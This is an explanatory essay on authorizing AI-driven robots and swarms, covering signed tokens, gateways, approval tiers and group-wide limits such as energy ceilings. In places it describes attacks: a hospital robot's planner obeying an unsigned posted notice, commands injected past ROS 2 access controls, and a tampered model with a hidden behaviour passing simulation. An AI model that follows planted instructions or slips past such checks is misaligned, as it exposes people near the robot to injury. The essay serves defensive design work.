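# Authorizing robot swarms and approving actions faster than human reaction time: two open problems

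## What does it mean to authorize a robot, and what are the two open problems?

Authorizing a robot means establishing, before it moves, that a person or organization with the right to allow the movement has done so. For most of the history of industrial robots, this question hardly came up. An engineer programmed an arm to repeat one sequence behind a safety fence, and whoever switched it on authorized the whole sequence. AI models changed this because they generate movements that nobody programmed in advance. A robot that takes orders in ordinary language, views its surroundings through a camera and makes its own plan can do something its owner never asked for, and some of its actions can't be reversed.

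Several groups have designed software that authorizes a single robot, one request at a time. Two harder problems remain open: giving and enforcing permission for many robots that act together, and getting a person's approval for actions that end before the person can respond.

### Three questions about one delivery

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses the example of a hospital robot to show what authorization is and what it is easily confused with. An operator sends the robot to deliver a package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that station 101 is closed and all packages should go to station 103. The notice may be true, out of date or a trick. The language model that plans the robot's route treats the notice as a change of orders and produces a smooth, collision-free path to station 103.

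Authentication means checking who sent a command. The operator signed the original order, but the notice on the wall is unsigned. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

May the robot do this? That is authorization, and the answer is no, since the operator allowed station 101 and nothing else.

Whether the robot can make the trip without hurting anybody is a question of functional safety, the engineering of machines so that they do not injure people even when a part fails. Here it can, so a collision check alone would let the trip go ahead.

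A properly authorized action can also be unsafe. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot with a legitimate instruction to fetch a pallet. At 1.2 m/s, the robot travels 0.3 m in the quarter of a second before its brakes respond and another 0.45 m while braking. With a 0.2 m margin, it needs 0.95 m of clear floor. If something blocks the view and leaves only 0.8 m of reliable clearance, the robot should not make the move, even though the instruction is legitimate.

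Writers use "authorization" in different senses. Or's "runtime action authorization" covers physical safety and the quality of the sensor data as well as permission. Chepuri and Srivastava keep two separate gates and let the robot move only when both accept. The narrower sense, permission alone, is more helpful here because collision checking cannot establish who may send medicine where. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a signature does not prove that the order was sensible and offers no protection when the order is too broad.

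### What the robot carries, and what a person adds

A robot's principal is the person or organization whose authority it acts under. In the hospital, the principals are the operator and the hospital the operator acts for. *GAP* (2026) proposes a protocol for software agents and physical devices in which an actor declares its capabilities and an operator grants its permissions.

There are two common ways to record such a grant. A door can have a list of everyone who may open it, or each visitor can carry a pass. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares the two and favours the pass, known as a capability token. The token is a signed record of who holds it, who granted it, what it gives access to, and the limits on that access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) would add an expiry time, whether the holder may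 pass the authority on, and which actions still need a person's approval.

Tokens are attractive for robots because a robot can carry one with it. In *AgentCap* (2026), a design for AI agents, a verifier can confirm a token's signature without contacting the issuer, which would suit a machine with a poor radio link. But the signature covers only what was true when the token was signed, so the design also relies on a gateway, software between the AI model and whatever it acts on, to check whether the token has expired, been used up or been withdrawn.

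Withdrawing an authorization before it expires is called revocation, and it is weaker than stopping the robot. In the architecture that *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes for groups of robots, revocation takes effect at the next request, so an action already under way can finish.

Approval is a person's yes or no to a particular request, given before the action. It is much narrower than authorization, since a gateway can allow thousands of commands under one token without asking anyone. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for laboratory instruments, ties each approval to one action with exact settings, and the instrument accepts each approval only once. *Faramesh* (2026), which governs software agents, suspends the action until a person answers, a timer runs out or new information arrives. Even after a yes, the software evaluates the request again with the answer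 included before the action can proceed. Other schemes, including *SINT Protocol* (2026) from the company SINT Labs, sort actions into approval tiers, so that reading a sensor needs no approval and an irreversible action needs approval from at least one person.

### The layers between an instruction and a motor

A modern robot turns an instruction into movement through three layers. The top layer, a language model or a vision-language-action model, turns "take the medicine to station 101" into a plan. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a vision-language-action model treats control as predicting the next item in a mixed sequence of images and words, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text. The middle layer, a planner, turns the plan into a path, which is a series of positions and speeds that the machine can follow. At the bottom, a controller reads the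 sensors, compares the robot's position with the path, commands the motors and starts again. This cycle, called the control loop, typically runs tens to thousands of times a second.

Chepuri and Srivastava note that the middle layer may translate a vague plan into a command with more power than the task needs, and that the controller may carry out a valid command at a dangerous moment. So it matters where the permission check happens. Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), a draft specification for authorizing physical AI, puts the check at the planning layer and excludes it from the motor loop, where there would be no time for it. As a result, the check covers the intended action but not most of the individual motor commands.

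That arrangement also assumes that the layers stay separate, but they may not. In an essay on the safety of physical AI, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson point to π0.5, a general-purpose robot model in which a dedicated component directly generates short runs of low-level actions. They expect that some of the AI in any robot will have to run inside fast control loops, and that methods for monitoring it must therefore become much more efficient.

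### Fleets and swarms

A fleet is a group of robots directed by a central dispatcher, as in a warehouse. Robots in a swarm coordinate largely among themselves, so nobody commands each one individually. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) describes coordinated behaviour that emerges from the robots' interactions with one another and with their environment.

A dispatcher is a natural place to check permissions for the whole group, but a swarm may have no such place. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, study swarms that robots join and leave during operation. They observe that no single entity decides which robots belong, what roles they play or what resources they get.

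Some designs lie in between. Qin and colleagues imagine one robot carrying a package, a second opening a secured door and a third inspecting the destination. Each robot keeps its own rules and lists its abilities in a shared register. The right to request an action is granted separately from the right to execute it, so the first robot may have the right to ask for the door to be opened, but the second is not obliged to open it.

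### Twenty drones and one supervisor

Imagine twenty drones inspecting a long bridge. Each weighs 2 kg, can fly at up to 10 m/s and receives a new velocity command, which sets its direction and speed, 100 times a second. The drones divide the work among themselves, and one supervisor watches them all on a screen. Each drone carries a token, issued in the supervisor's name, that lets it fly close to the bridge at any speed up to its maximum until the shift ends.

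The first open problem is that every drone can keep to its own token while the group does something the supervisor would never have allowed. Ten drones might gather above a footpath where the maintenance crew is standing, each inside its permitted area and under its speed limit. No drone's token limits how many drones may hover over people at once, how close they may come to one another or how much energy they may carry in total. Perlo and colleagues mention another case, in which a swarm gets caught in a jam and its members run over people while trying to free themselves. A single token for the whole group could set such limits, but a person or system would have to enforce it even though each drone may see only its neighbours, and it would have to remain valid when a drone drops out or a replacement arrives.

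The second problem is that some actions are over before a person can approve them, and it arises even with a single drone. Suppose a gust pushes the drone towards a cable and its software requests permission to swerve out of the permitted area. By the time the supervisor has noticed the request, understood it and pressed a key, the drone has either swerved or hit the cable. Software agents mostly avoid this problem because a payment or a file deletion can wait for approval. A drone in a gust cannot wait in the same way, and even hovering is an action with consequences. Helixar Labs require a robot that gets no answer in time to enter a safe stop, for example by braking, hovering or landing, but whether any of these is safe depends on where the robot is when the time runs out.

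The two problems make each other worse. Twenty drones produce more requests than one, and the same supervisor has to handle them all. *SINT Protocol* lists as an open limitation the burden on operators when requests are frequently escalated, meaning referred to a person. The requests also depend on one another. Whether one drone may cross into the next section of the bridge depends on where its neighbour is heading, so the supervisor needs to know what the whole group is doing before deciding on any one request.

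A remedy for one problem can also make the other worse. Sending every request through a single check on the whole group adds delay when there is least time to spare. But nobody may be able to see what the group is doing if each drone decides for itself at machine speed.

### Where the discussion comes from, and how far to trust it

Most of the tested knowledge comes from two older fields. The Australian Army Research Centre traces the idea of swarm intelligence in machines to work on cellular robotic systems, in which simple machines organized themselves through contact with their nearest neighbours. Early swarm studies asked how robots could gather in one place or divide up labour. Garzón Ramos and Hauert's review lists among the landmarks a thousand-robot swarm that assembled itself into shapes, reported in *Science* in 2014. The same review describes the design of large swarms for real-world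 use as "a mess", a term from management theory for problems so entangled that nobody can solve them one by one. These include safety, security, regulation and cost.

Swarm research has paid little attention to permission. Zakir and colleagues write that the field has largely treated security as an afterthought, and that most studies assume either a fixed membership or robots without malicious intent. These assumptions are understandable, since one owner has usually deployed the whole swarm and needed nobody else's permission.

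The other older field is supervisory control, which studies people who oversee automated machines and step in when necessary instead of steering them. Its researchers were studying swarms well before language models were applied to them. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) cites a survey of human interaction with robot swarms by Kolling and colleagues, and a 2012 conference paper on human control of swarms when communication is slow.

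Many of the authorization proposals of 2026 adapt security software for AI agents that send messages, call programs and spend money. *GAP* applies one protocol to an industrial valve, a door lock, an infusion pump and an AI agent's use of software tools. This origin in agent software may explain why the proposals tend to handle separate requests better than continuous motion or groups of robots.

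A few papers do start from swarms. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026) lets a mission move to its next stage only when it has both sensor evidence and the required authorization. An independent analogue circuit on each machine can block unsafe commands. In *CommandSwarm* (2026), a language model translates a person's instruction into behaviour for the swarm, and fixed checks determine what may run. The system is only for research, teaching and controlled settings.

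These sources do not all deserve the same confidence. The 2014 swarm experiment and the survey by Kolling and colleagues appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The papers by Zakir, by Chepuri and Srivastava and by Qin are academic preprints, released without waiting for peer review, and *AgentCap* and *Faramesh* are also preprints. Other sources come from companies with an interest in the conclusions. SINT Labs wrote the preprint on its own protocol. Helixar, the company behind HDP-P, sells security products, and its specification page invites readers to book a demonstration. In a review of eleven streams of research, Or found that none supplies a complete authorization boundary between an AI model and physical execution. He published the review under the name of STATE16, a company he founded and leads as chief executive. His finding is still plausible, and Alt and colleagues, who are launching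 their own research laboratory, likewise call the field of physical AI safety "pre-paradigmatic".

None of this is an agreed standard. Helixar's underlying protocol for software agents is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Dalugoda (2026) filed the latest version, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, as an informational text on 6 October 2026. The companion paper, *HDP* (2026), describes the draft as an individual submission that no working group has yet adopted.

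Practical tests are even scarcer. *SINT Protocol* reports no validation on a real robot. Chepuri and Srivastava leave trials in a simulator or with standard robot software to future work, and Helixar labels its accounts of averted accidents hypothetical. Zakir and colleagues did test their membership rules on real robots, in an arena of one square metre.

Collision avoidance for swarms is further along. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports outdoor experiments in which the software detected all 140 deliberate attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds ahead. Earlier work had validated the core method only in simulation. Outdoors, its performance depended heavily on the hardware, and the researchers needed extensive field data before they considered a full-scale deployment safe. An authorization scheme that has run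 only on a laptop could also behave unexpectedly in the field.

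## How do current schemes authorize a single robot's action?

Most current schemes combine a signed token with a gateway. SINT Protocol and HDP-P describe this in enough detail to follow one command from start to finish. Suppose the bridge inspection supervisor tells one drone to fly to the next tower.

### One flight through the SINT gateway

The drone's AI model turns the instruction into a request. An adapter then converts the request to a standard form that specifies the software agent making it, the equipment to be controlled, the action, and physical details such as speed. The *SINT Protocol* README lists what the gateway does next.

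The gateway first checks that the request is complete and correctly formatted. It then checks that the token's signature is genuine and that the token has not expired or been revoked. Next, it checks the token's scope, which must cover this drone's flight controls and this kind of action. The gateway also counts the agent's recent requests under the token, compares the request with the token's physical limits and looks for forbidden sequences of actions. After these checks, it determines whether a person must approve the flight.

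Unlike ordinary software permissions, a SINT token can set physical limits on a robot's action, including a maximum speed, a maximum force and a permitted area, along with a time window. If a request from the AI model specifies 12 m/s and the token allows 10 m/s, the gateway rejects it. Because the limits are inside the signed token, nobody can loosen them by editing a settings file on the drone. But the gateway only checks the numbers in a request, so it cannot stop a gust from pushing the drone faster than the request stated. The README describes the permitted area as a polygon and lists no maximum height, so a drone far above the bridge could still count as inside its area.

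If the flight passes all these checks, the gateway assigns it to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Observe (T0) | Read a sensor, query a database | The gateway allows and logs it |
| Prepare (T1) | Save a waypoint, prepare a plan | The gateway allows it and keeps an audit record |
| Act (T2) | Move a robot, operate a gripper | The request waits for review |
| Commit (T3) | Enter a new kind of environment, do anything irreversible | The request waits for a person, or for several if the operator has set it up that way |

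Flying to the next tower moves the robot, so it belongs in the act tier. The request joins a queue on the supervisor's screen, and it fails if she refuses it or doesn't respond in time. The gateway's checks take a few milliseconds, but approval takes as long as the supervisor needs to respond.

The README puts individual velocity commands in the act tier too. The drone receives 100 of these every second, too many for a supervisor to review one by one. A single approval would have to cover the whole flight, but the README does not explain how it extends to the thousands of commands that follow.

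Conditions can also change while a request waits for approval. SINT runs its physical check before the request enters the queue, and the README lists no second check after approval. If the supervisor takes 40 seconds to answer and the maintenance crew walks out beneath the tower in that time, the action may go ahead based on a check made before they were there.

Software agents have a similar weakness. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three products in use. In twelve, the agent's action went beyond what the approval covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. The paper proposes an expiring reservation for one exact action, which the receiving system uses up as it carries out the action. This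 works well for a database, where software can compare version numbers to see whether a record has changed. Software can't check the ground under a tower this way, so the drone would have to look again before setting off.

A gateway also needs a rule for what happens when part of it breaks. *GAP* requires checks on anything that affects a physical system to fail closed, meaning that the action is blocked if the check cannot finish. SINT makes an exception for billing and request limits, so the robot can still act if either fails. The billing exception seems reasonable, since a broken billing database should not ground a drone. But while the request counter is down, a malfunctioning agent could flood the gateway.

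Finally, the gateway records its decision in a log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The log does not show what the drone did after the decision, so for its stricter tiers, a later version of *SINT Protocol* can add a second receipt after the action and link it to the first.

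### Does a nearby person raise the tier?

The README of *SINT Protocol* lists four conditions that raise a tier:

- a sensor detects a person in the workspace;
- the software agent has a low trust score or has recently failed;
- the robot is near a physical boundary or in an unstructured environment;
- the action is unlike those that SINT's users have validated.

According to the text, each condition adds one tier. So if somebody is standing near the tower, the flight should move from the act tier to the commit tier, and the supervisor may need a colleague to approve it with her.

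But the formula in the same document takes a maximum:

Tier = max(base tier, Δ human, Δ trust, Δ environment, Δ novelty)

The flight has a base tier of 2. If the nearby person contributes a 1, the maximum is still 2. On this reading, the conditions could only raise an action from observe to prepare, and both are automatic. A nearby person would never lead to an extra approval, which cannot be what SINT Labs intended.

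A more sensible reading of the formula is that each condition could produce a complete tier, one step above the base, and the gateway could then take the highest. The flight would move to commit, as the text suggests. Taking the maximum would still differ from adding the conditions when several hold at once. Suppose the drone tries to save a waypoint, which is in the prepare tier, while a person is nearby and its trust score is low. The maximum gives the act tier, but addition gives commit. Addition also needs a ceiling, since a flight with two conditions would otherwise end up in a nonexistent fifth tier.

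The abstract of the *SINT Protocol* preprint mentions the four tiers but not the rule for combining the conditions, and a later copy of the README still contains both versions of the rule. A plan for home robots in the May 2026 copy of *SINT Protocol* suggests that a person's presence should have an effect. Under that plan, which SINT Labs has scheduled for 2027, a robot vacuum cleaner would move up to the act tier when somebody is in the room. Until SINT Labs settles the rule, two engineers could follow the same README and build gateways that require different approvals.

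SINT also keeps a running score for each AI model. Once the score passes a threshold, all later requests from that model move up a tier. One term in the published formula adds to the score when the log is intact, which seems backwards unless the term's weight is negative. SINT Labs acknowledge in the preprint that their thresholds for detecting drift are rules of thumb.

### The same flight under HDP-P

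HDP-P has its own token, the Embodied Delegation Token. In the draft specification, Helixar Labs give an example for an industrial arm that picks and places parts in an assembly cell. The basic token identifies the person granting the authority, describes the purpose in words and lists the software tools the AI model may use. The physical extension has five groups of fields:

- the robot's type, model, hardware identity and workspace;
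- the actions it may take, the zones it must avoid, and its limits on force (50 newtons in the example) and speed (0.25 m/s);
- the highest permitted class of irreversible action;
- a fingerprint of the AI model's weights, a record of the training run and a yes or no for whether the model passed validation in simulation;
- whether the robot may pass its authority on.

Stating the purpose in words helps a person who reads the log later, but a gateway cannot easily check whether a movement serves "pick and place parts". Under the stricter scheme in *AgentCap*, the agent declares an intent, and the policy engine issues a token only if that intent is on the capability's list of approved purposes. The agent could still declare one purpose and pursue another, but it could not reuse a token from one job for an unrelated one.

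The fingerprint of the weights ties the permission to one version of the AI model. If somebody replaces the model after the supervisor signs, the fingerprints no longer match and the gateway rejects the token. Helixar Labs present this as a defence against attackers who tamper with a model during training, but it works only if the tampering happens after the signing. If an attacker has already planted a hidden behaviour and the model passes its tests in simulation, the supervisor will sign the tampered model's fingerprint.

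The software that plans the robot's actions must also place each action in one of four classes. Class 0 is fully reversible, such as reading a sensor or holding a position. Class 1 takes some effort to reverse, such as moving an object or opening a door. Actions in these two classes can go ahead with a valid token. Class 2 covers actions that people cannot practically undo, such as cutting material or dispensing a fluid. The principal must confirm these before the robot starts. Class 3 is irreversible and potentially harmful, such as a surgical incision. The token must explicitly allow it, and a second authorized person must confirm independently. If no answer arrives in time, the robot enters a safe stop.

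The drone can fly back from the next tower, which suggests that the flight is class 1. Under HDP-P, it would leave without anyone's approval, while under SINT it would wait for the supervisor. HDP-P classifies an action by whether people can undo it, while SINT sends almost any movement for review. HDP-P interrupts the supervisor less often, but it depends more on classifying each action correctly. For example, a flight over a footpath is easy to reverse if the path is empty, but not if the drone hits somebody.

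Helixar Labs require the planning software to classify the action according to the real surroundings, because a movement that is harmless in simulation may be dangerous in the workplace. They leave open whether the specification should define the classes or whether surgery, industry and road vehicles should each have their own definitions. If an AI model classifies the action, an error or manipulation could cause it to label a dangerous action as harmless, and the action would then proceed without the confirmation.

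The draft's examples show that this is not settled. The sample token permits nothing above class 1 but also requires confirmation for class 2, and it is unclear why the robot would request confirmation of an action that its token rules out. In one of the company's hypothetical accidents, an AI model sends a command for an arm to move at high speed towards an occupied bay. The token limits the arm to 0.25 m/s and excludes a zone for personnel, so the gateway should apparently refuse the command outright. Instead, it treats the movement as class 2 and waits for a person to confirm it. A tired supervisor who pressed "yes" would approve a movement that the token was meant to prevent.

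### What the decision depends on

Or gives a more general account of the decision that these gateways make:

decision = G(a, s, C, e)

Here, *a* is the action the AI model proposes and *s* is the robot's estimate of the state of the world. *C* is the set of constraints in force, such as speed limits and restricted zones, and *e* is the evidence available at that moment, including whether the sensors are working. The function G returns one of five decisions: authorize, modify, block, fall back or escalate.

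For the drone, modifying could mean cutting a requested speed of 12 m/s to 10 m/s, and escalating would mean asking the supervisor. Falling back means doing something else, such as landing. SINT's gateway returns only allow, deny or escalate, which doesn't specify what a drone in the air should do after a refusal.

The estimate *s* may also be wrong. Suppose the drone must stay at least 3 m from any cable and its software estimates that the nearest one is 4 m away. Satellite positioning is often poor beneath a bridge, and if the estimate could be off by 1.5 m, the cable may be only 2.5 m away. A cautious version of the function authorizes an action only if it satisfies every constraint in every state the robot might plausibly be in, so it would not authorize this flight.

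Because the test is so cautious, fewer actions pass as the sensors get worse, and eventually even hovering might fail. The drone then needs a fallback that someone has judged acceptable in advance.

Letting an AI model fly whenever it is confident enough would not ensure that the supervisor had allowed the flight. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to an action based on its observations and instructions, and it reflects how well the action fits what the model learned in training. Confidence can also be high when the observations are wrong. If the camera has missed a cable, the model may be highly confident about a route straight through it.

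Or's term for this kind of mistake is "silent failure", because the robot carries on as normal and no error appears. He describes a warehouse robot with an out-of-date map. The map shows a clear aisle, so the AI model proposes a shortcut. The instruction to fetch a pallet passes its check, and the motor controller accepts the movement because it relies on the same map. Extra checks would not have helped unless one tested whether the map was still correct.

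A model's confidence is useful if it accurately reflects the model's uncertainty, because the gateway can then be more cautious when confidence is low. In Or's terms, confidence can be part of the evidence *e*, but it cannot replace G.

His function is a way to compare systems, not a piece of software, so someone still has to write each constraint in a form a computer can evaluate. That is easy for "Stay 3 m from cables" but much harder for "Don't startle the people working on the bridge."

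### Why existing robot security is not enough

Many robots run on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, whose programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. Its security layer, SROS2, gives each program a certificate that establishes its identity and a signed list of the topics on which it may send or receive messages. For example, a drone's camera program cannot steer the drone unless its list allows it to send messages on the velocity topic.

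But SROS2 does not check what a message contains. If the planner may send velocity commands, it may send any speed in any direction, including 10 m/s towards the crew. A comparison table in *SINT Protocol* marks SROS2 as lacking both physical limits and approval tiers. The paper is promoting its own product, but it is right about this. *Faramesh* makes the same criticism of identity systems in general, which control who may act but not whether a particular action should go ahead.

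A gateway protects the drone only if every command has to pass through it. SROS2 could still help by letting only the gateway send messages on the velocity topic, but that protection is imperfect. The README of *SINT Protocol* cites research presented at a 2022 computer security conference that found four critical vulnerabilities in SROS2, including ways for an attacker to bypass the access controls and insert commands.

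The README also mentions a vulnerability from September 2025 that could have let malware spread between Unitree robots over Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, because the robots had encryption keys built into their software. SINT Labs claim that their tokens and revocation prevent this kind of attack. That claim seems too strong, because a command that arrives over the robot's own Bluetooth link may never reach the gateway. To stop it, the robot itself would have to refuse any command that the gateway had not approved.

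### What has anyone tested?

The May 2026 copy of the *SINT Protocol* README reports 1,772 passing software tests. Tests like these can show that the gateway rejects an expired token or a speed above the limit, but not that a drone stays within its limits in the wind. SINT lacks trials on real robots, and the *SINT Protocol* preprint acknowledges that it also lacks mechanized formal verification, meaning a computer-checked mathematical proof. The README's promise that no action ever bypasses the gateway is therefore an unproven design goal.

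SINT Labs have become more careful in their claims. They describe version 1.1 of the preprint, dated 25 May 2026, as a "credibility-discipline pass". One copy of the README advertised log receipts backed by secure hardware, but a later copy of *SINT Protocol* lists that backing as planned. The later copy also includes set-ups for validation in the robot simulators Gazebo and Isaac Sim. Simulation would be a sensible step before trials on real robots but would not replace them.

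The evidence for HDP-P is thinner. In a demonstration by Helixar Labs, an attacker inserts a command for a physical device into a system running the AI model Gemma 4. The software finds that the command is outside the token's scope and blocks it before it reaches the device. This shows that the check can work in a case the company chose, but not how often the software would miss an attack or stop a legitimate action. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test of either scheme.

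*Faramesh* has more detailed results, although only for software agents on a single computer. Its developer tried 10,000 times to call a tool without going through the gateway, and every attempt failed because the program that carries out actions rejected anything without the gateway's signed permission. A robot's motor controller would need to do the same. The paper's results are hard to reconcile, however. It reports "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by its own definition means that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without valid permission. It attributes the gap to deliberately introduced faults and malformed requests, but does not explain why any of them ran.

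Work in the ROS community is at an earlier stage. In the forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a developer describes RLSOK, a tool that compares a robot's ROS 2 set-up with an approved baseline. If the set-up passes, the tool returns "WOULD_ALLOW". The developer warns that this result is neither permission to run the robot nor a claim that running it is safe. The trial used simulated hardware and sent no movement commands.

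## Why do permissions for individual robots not add up to a permission for the swarm?

A gateway like SINT's checks each robot's request against that robot's token. Twenty robots can each pass this check and still do something together that the supervisor would have refused. Better software for checking individual requests will not fix this, because the problem is how the permissions combine.

Write A₁ for the set of actions that the first drone's token permits, A₂ for the second drone's set, and so on up to A₂₀. If each drone may choose freely from its own set, the group may take any combination in the product

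A₁ × A₂ × … × A₂₀

which contains every way of picking one permitted action for each drone. Now let C be the set of combinations that the supervisor would accept. The tokens are enough only if every combination in the product also belongs to C. A check on one drone cannot establish this, because whether a combination belongs to C depends on what the other nineteen are doing.

### Twenty drones under an energy ceiling

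Kinetic energy is half the mass multiplied by the square of the speed, so a 2 kg drone's energy in joules equals the square of its speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s, each of the bridge drones carries 100 J, and all twenty together carry 2,000 J. The bridge's owner might set a ceiling of 1,000 J for the whole group, to limit the damage if the drones all lose control together. The swarm would then be at twice the ceiling even though every drone complies with its own token.

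Tighter tokens can guarantee that the swarm stays within the 1,000 J ceiling, but they can also slow the drones unnecessarily. An equal split gives each drone 50 J, which limits its speed to about 7.1 m/s. If ten drones are on the ground with flat batteries, the other ten can use only 500 J between them, even though they could fly at full speed without breaking the ceiling. Each therefore takes 14 seconds to cover 100 m instead of 10.

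The split also rules out nearly all the combinations that the owner would accept. If each drone can have any energy from 0 to 100 J and every combination has equal weight, then by symmetry half of all combinations total 1,000 J or less. The equal split permits only combinations in which no drone exceeds 50 J. These make up one in 2²⁰ of all combinations, or about one in 524,000 of the acceptable ones. No other fixed split permits more. This calculation exaggerates the practical loss, because drones do not choose their speeds at random, but it shows that separate limits describe a shared limit poorly.

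Attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may be narrower than its source but never wider, doesn't help either. If the supervisor's own token allows 10 m/s, she can issue twenty tokens for 10 m/s without breaking the rule, because it compares each token with its source and never adds the tokens together. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks the actions of software agents, has a similar rule for agents that pass work to other agents, but Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, still calls individual policies "necessary but not sufficient". His example is a customer-service system in which ten agents each stay within their own budget but together spend more than the whole job should cost.

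The owner also has to choose the right quantity to add up. A drone hovering 30 m above the footpath has no kinetic energy, but if its motors fail, it will hit the ground with almost 590 J, ignoring air resistance. A limit on kinetic energy alone would allow all twenty drones to hover over the maintenance crew, so it would also have to account for height to protect them.

Existing limits on impact energy can have the same gap. According to a rough summary by Rupprecht Law, a drone lawyer's website, US rules on flying over people limit each aircraft's impact energy to the equivalent of 11 foot-pounds (about 15 J) in one category and 25 foot-pounds (about 34 J) in another. Twenty aircraft just under the lower limit could together deliver nearly 300 J.

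### Totals, separations and patterns

Energy is one total that the supervisor can add up over all the drones and cap. Noise is another, although decibels can't simply be added together. Twenty equally loud drones at the same distance are 13 decibels louder than one, so a worker who would hear 70 decibels from a single drone would hear 83 from the group. The number of drones in a block of airspace is also a total, and it matters most when every robot has a reason to be in the same place. *Congestion control of robotic swarms in the common target problem* (Tavares dos Passos, 2023) gives the example of a swarm collecting a leaked toxic substance, where all the robots must visit the same area and need traffic control to reduce congestion.

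Whether two robots are far enough apart depends on where both of them are. Two drones may each have permission to fly past the same tower, but they must not do so at the same moment. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, though each drone only has to track the few others near it. Control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a robot out of forbidden states, can enforce a minimum distance inside the control loop. The supervisor could also give each drone its own stretch of the bridge, but then no drone could take over when its neighbour failed.

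Robots from different owners may not even agree on the distance. *Agree to Disagree* (2026) drops the usual assumption that every robot in a flock uses the same distance. Each robot negotiates by observing its neighbours, without exchanging messages. The method worked in simulations and could help if two companies' drones met at the bridge. However, the supervisor would not have approved the distance the robots settled on, so each token would still need a minimum distance that the robots could not negotiate below.

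Patterns are much harder to write into a permission. Drones might encircle a worker, robots might block every exit from a room, or several cameras might take harmless pictures that together reveal where somebody goes each day. People object to these arrangements because of what they mean or what they make possible, and a list of the robots' speeds and positions doesn't include that information.

Suppose an engineer tries to forbid encirclement. She begins with a rule that the drones may not form a polygon around a person. But drones inspecting both sides of a long bridge would break this rule whenever someone is on the bridge. She then limits the rule to drones within 5 m of the person that leave no gap wider than 90 degrees. Now the rule misses two drones that trap a worker on a narrow walkway, one in front and one behind, and it forbids four drones from surrounding him for a second as they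 fly past. To correct these mistakes, she needs to know where the handrails are, how long the drones stay and whether the worker can get past them.

A pattern can also appear without any robot moving. If a robot is parked in front of one of two exits, people can still leave through the other until somebody locks it. Surveillance may cause harm weeks after the flight, when someone combines the pictures. No check on movement could catch that, so the limit would have to apply to how people store and use the images.

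SINT's gateway checks for forbidden sequences of actions, which could catch some patterns that unfold over time. But someone has to list the sequences beforehand, and a check that followed one agent at a time would miss a sequence divided among several. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that groups of AI agents could acquire "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses". The report covers agents built on language models, not robots, but the same difficulty applies to swarms because a supervisor cannot list a capability that nobody has thought of.

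### Four ways to enforce a total

Totals are easier to enforce because software can compute them. The main choice is where to keep the sum.

| Method | What it needs from the radio network | What happens when messages are late |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Nothing, once the drones have their tokens | The total holds, but idle drones' shares go to waste |
| Central counter | A link from every drone to the counter | The total overshoots if drones report afterwards; drones wait if they must ask first |
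| Shares that drones lend one another | A link between lender and borrower | Some capacity is temporarily unavailable; a badly timed return can cause an overshoot |
| Agreement among neighbours | Frequent messages along a chain that connects every drone | Drones use old estimates, so the total may be too high or too low |

Fixed shares work well until the swarm's membership changes. Suppose one drone loses radio contact and the supervisor launches a replacement with its own 50 J. If the missing drone is still flying, 21 shares are in use and the total could reach 1,050 J. She could wait for the missing drone's token to expire before launching the replacement. Short-lived tokens would shorten that wait, but every drone would need the radio to renew them.

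Microsoft's toolkit uses a central counter. In Siddique's example, three agents report 40, 35 and 30 calls to outside software within a minute. The total of 105 is over the limit of 100, so the counter slows the group down, but only after the agents have made the extra calls.

Five extra calls rarely hurt anyone, but an overshoot in energy could. Suppose all twenty drones are flying at 7 m/s, with a combined kinetic energy of 980 J, and begin to accelerate at 5 m/s². If the order to stop accelerating takes half a second to arrive, they will reach 9.5 m/s and 1,805 J. Software can refuse the next call, but the drones must stop accelerating and then brake to get back under the ceiling.

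The counter could instead require a drone to get approval before it speeds up. Late messages would then delay the drone but not push the total over its limit, although a drone that had to dodge a cable might not have time to wait. A counter also reintroduces a central point of failure, which swarm designers try to avoid. If it breaks, either all the drones stop or none of them has a limit. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of such a point among a swarm's advantages.

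A counter may also cover only one organization's robots. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which several organizations share an environment and none controls the whole. If two inspection companies worked on the same bridge, each with its own 1,000 J counter, the total could reach 2,000 J without either counter showing a problem.

Lending makes better use of the energy allotted to idle drones. A drone on the ground could lend its 50 J to a neighbour, which could then fly at 10 m/s. The lender must lower its own limit before it sends the message granting the loan, and the borrower may raise its limit only after the message arrives. If the message is lost, neither drone can use the 50 J and the total stays under the ceiling. Each loan also needs a serial number, so that a borrower that receives the same message twice counts it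 only once.

Returning the share is harder. If the loan ends at a fixed time, the borrower has to start braking about 0.6 seconds before then to slow from 10 to 7.1 m/s. If its clock runs slightly behind the lender's, both drones may briefly use the same 50 J. It would be safer for the borrower to slow down before sending a message to return the share, but the lender would have to stay on the ground until the message arrived. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this method on robots.

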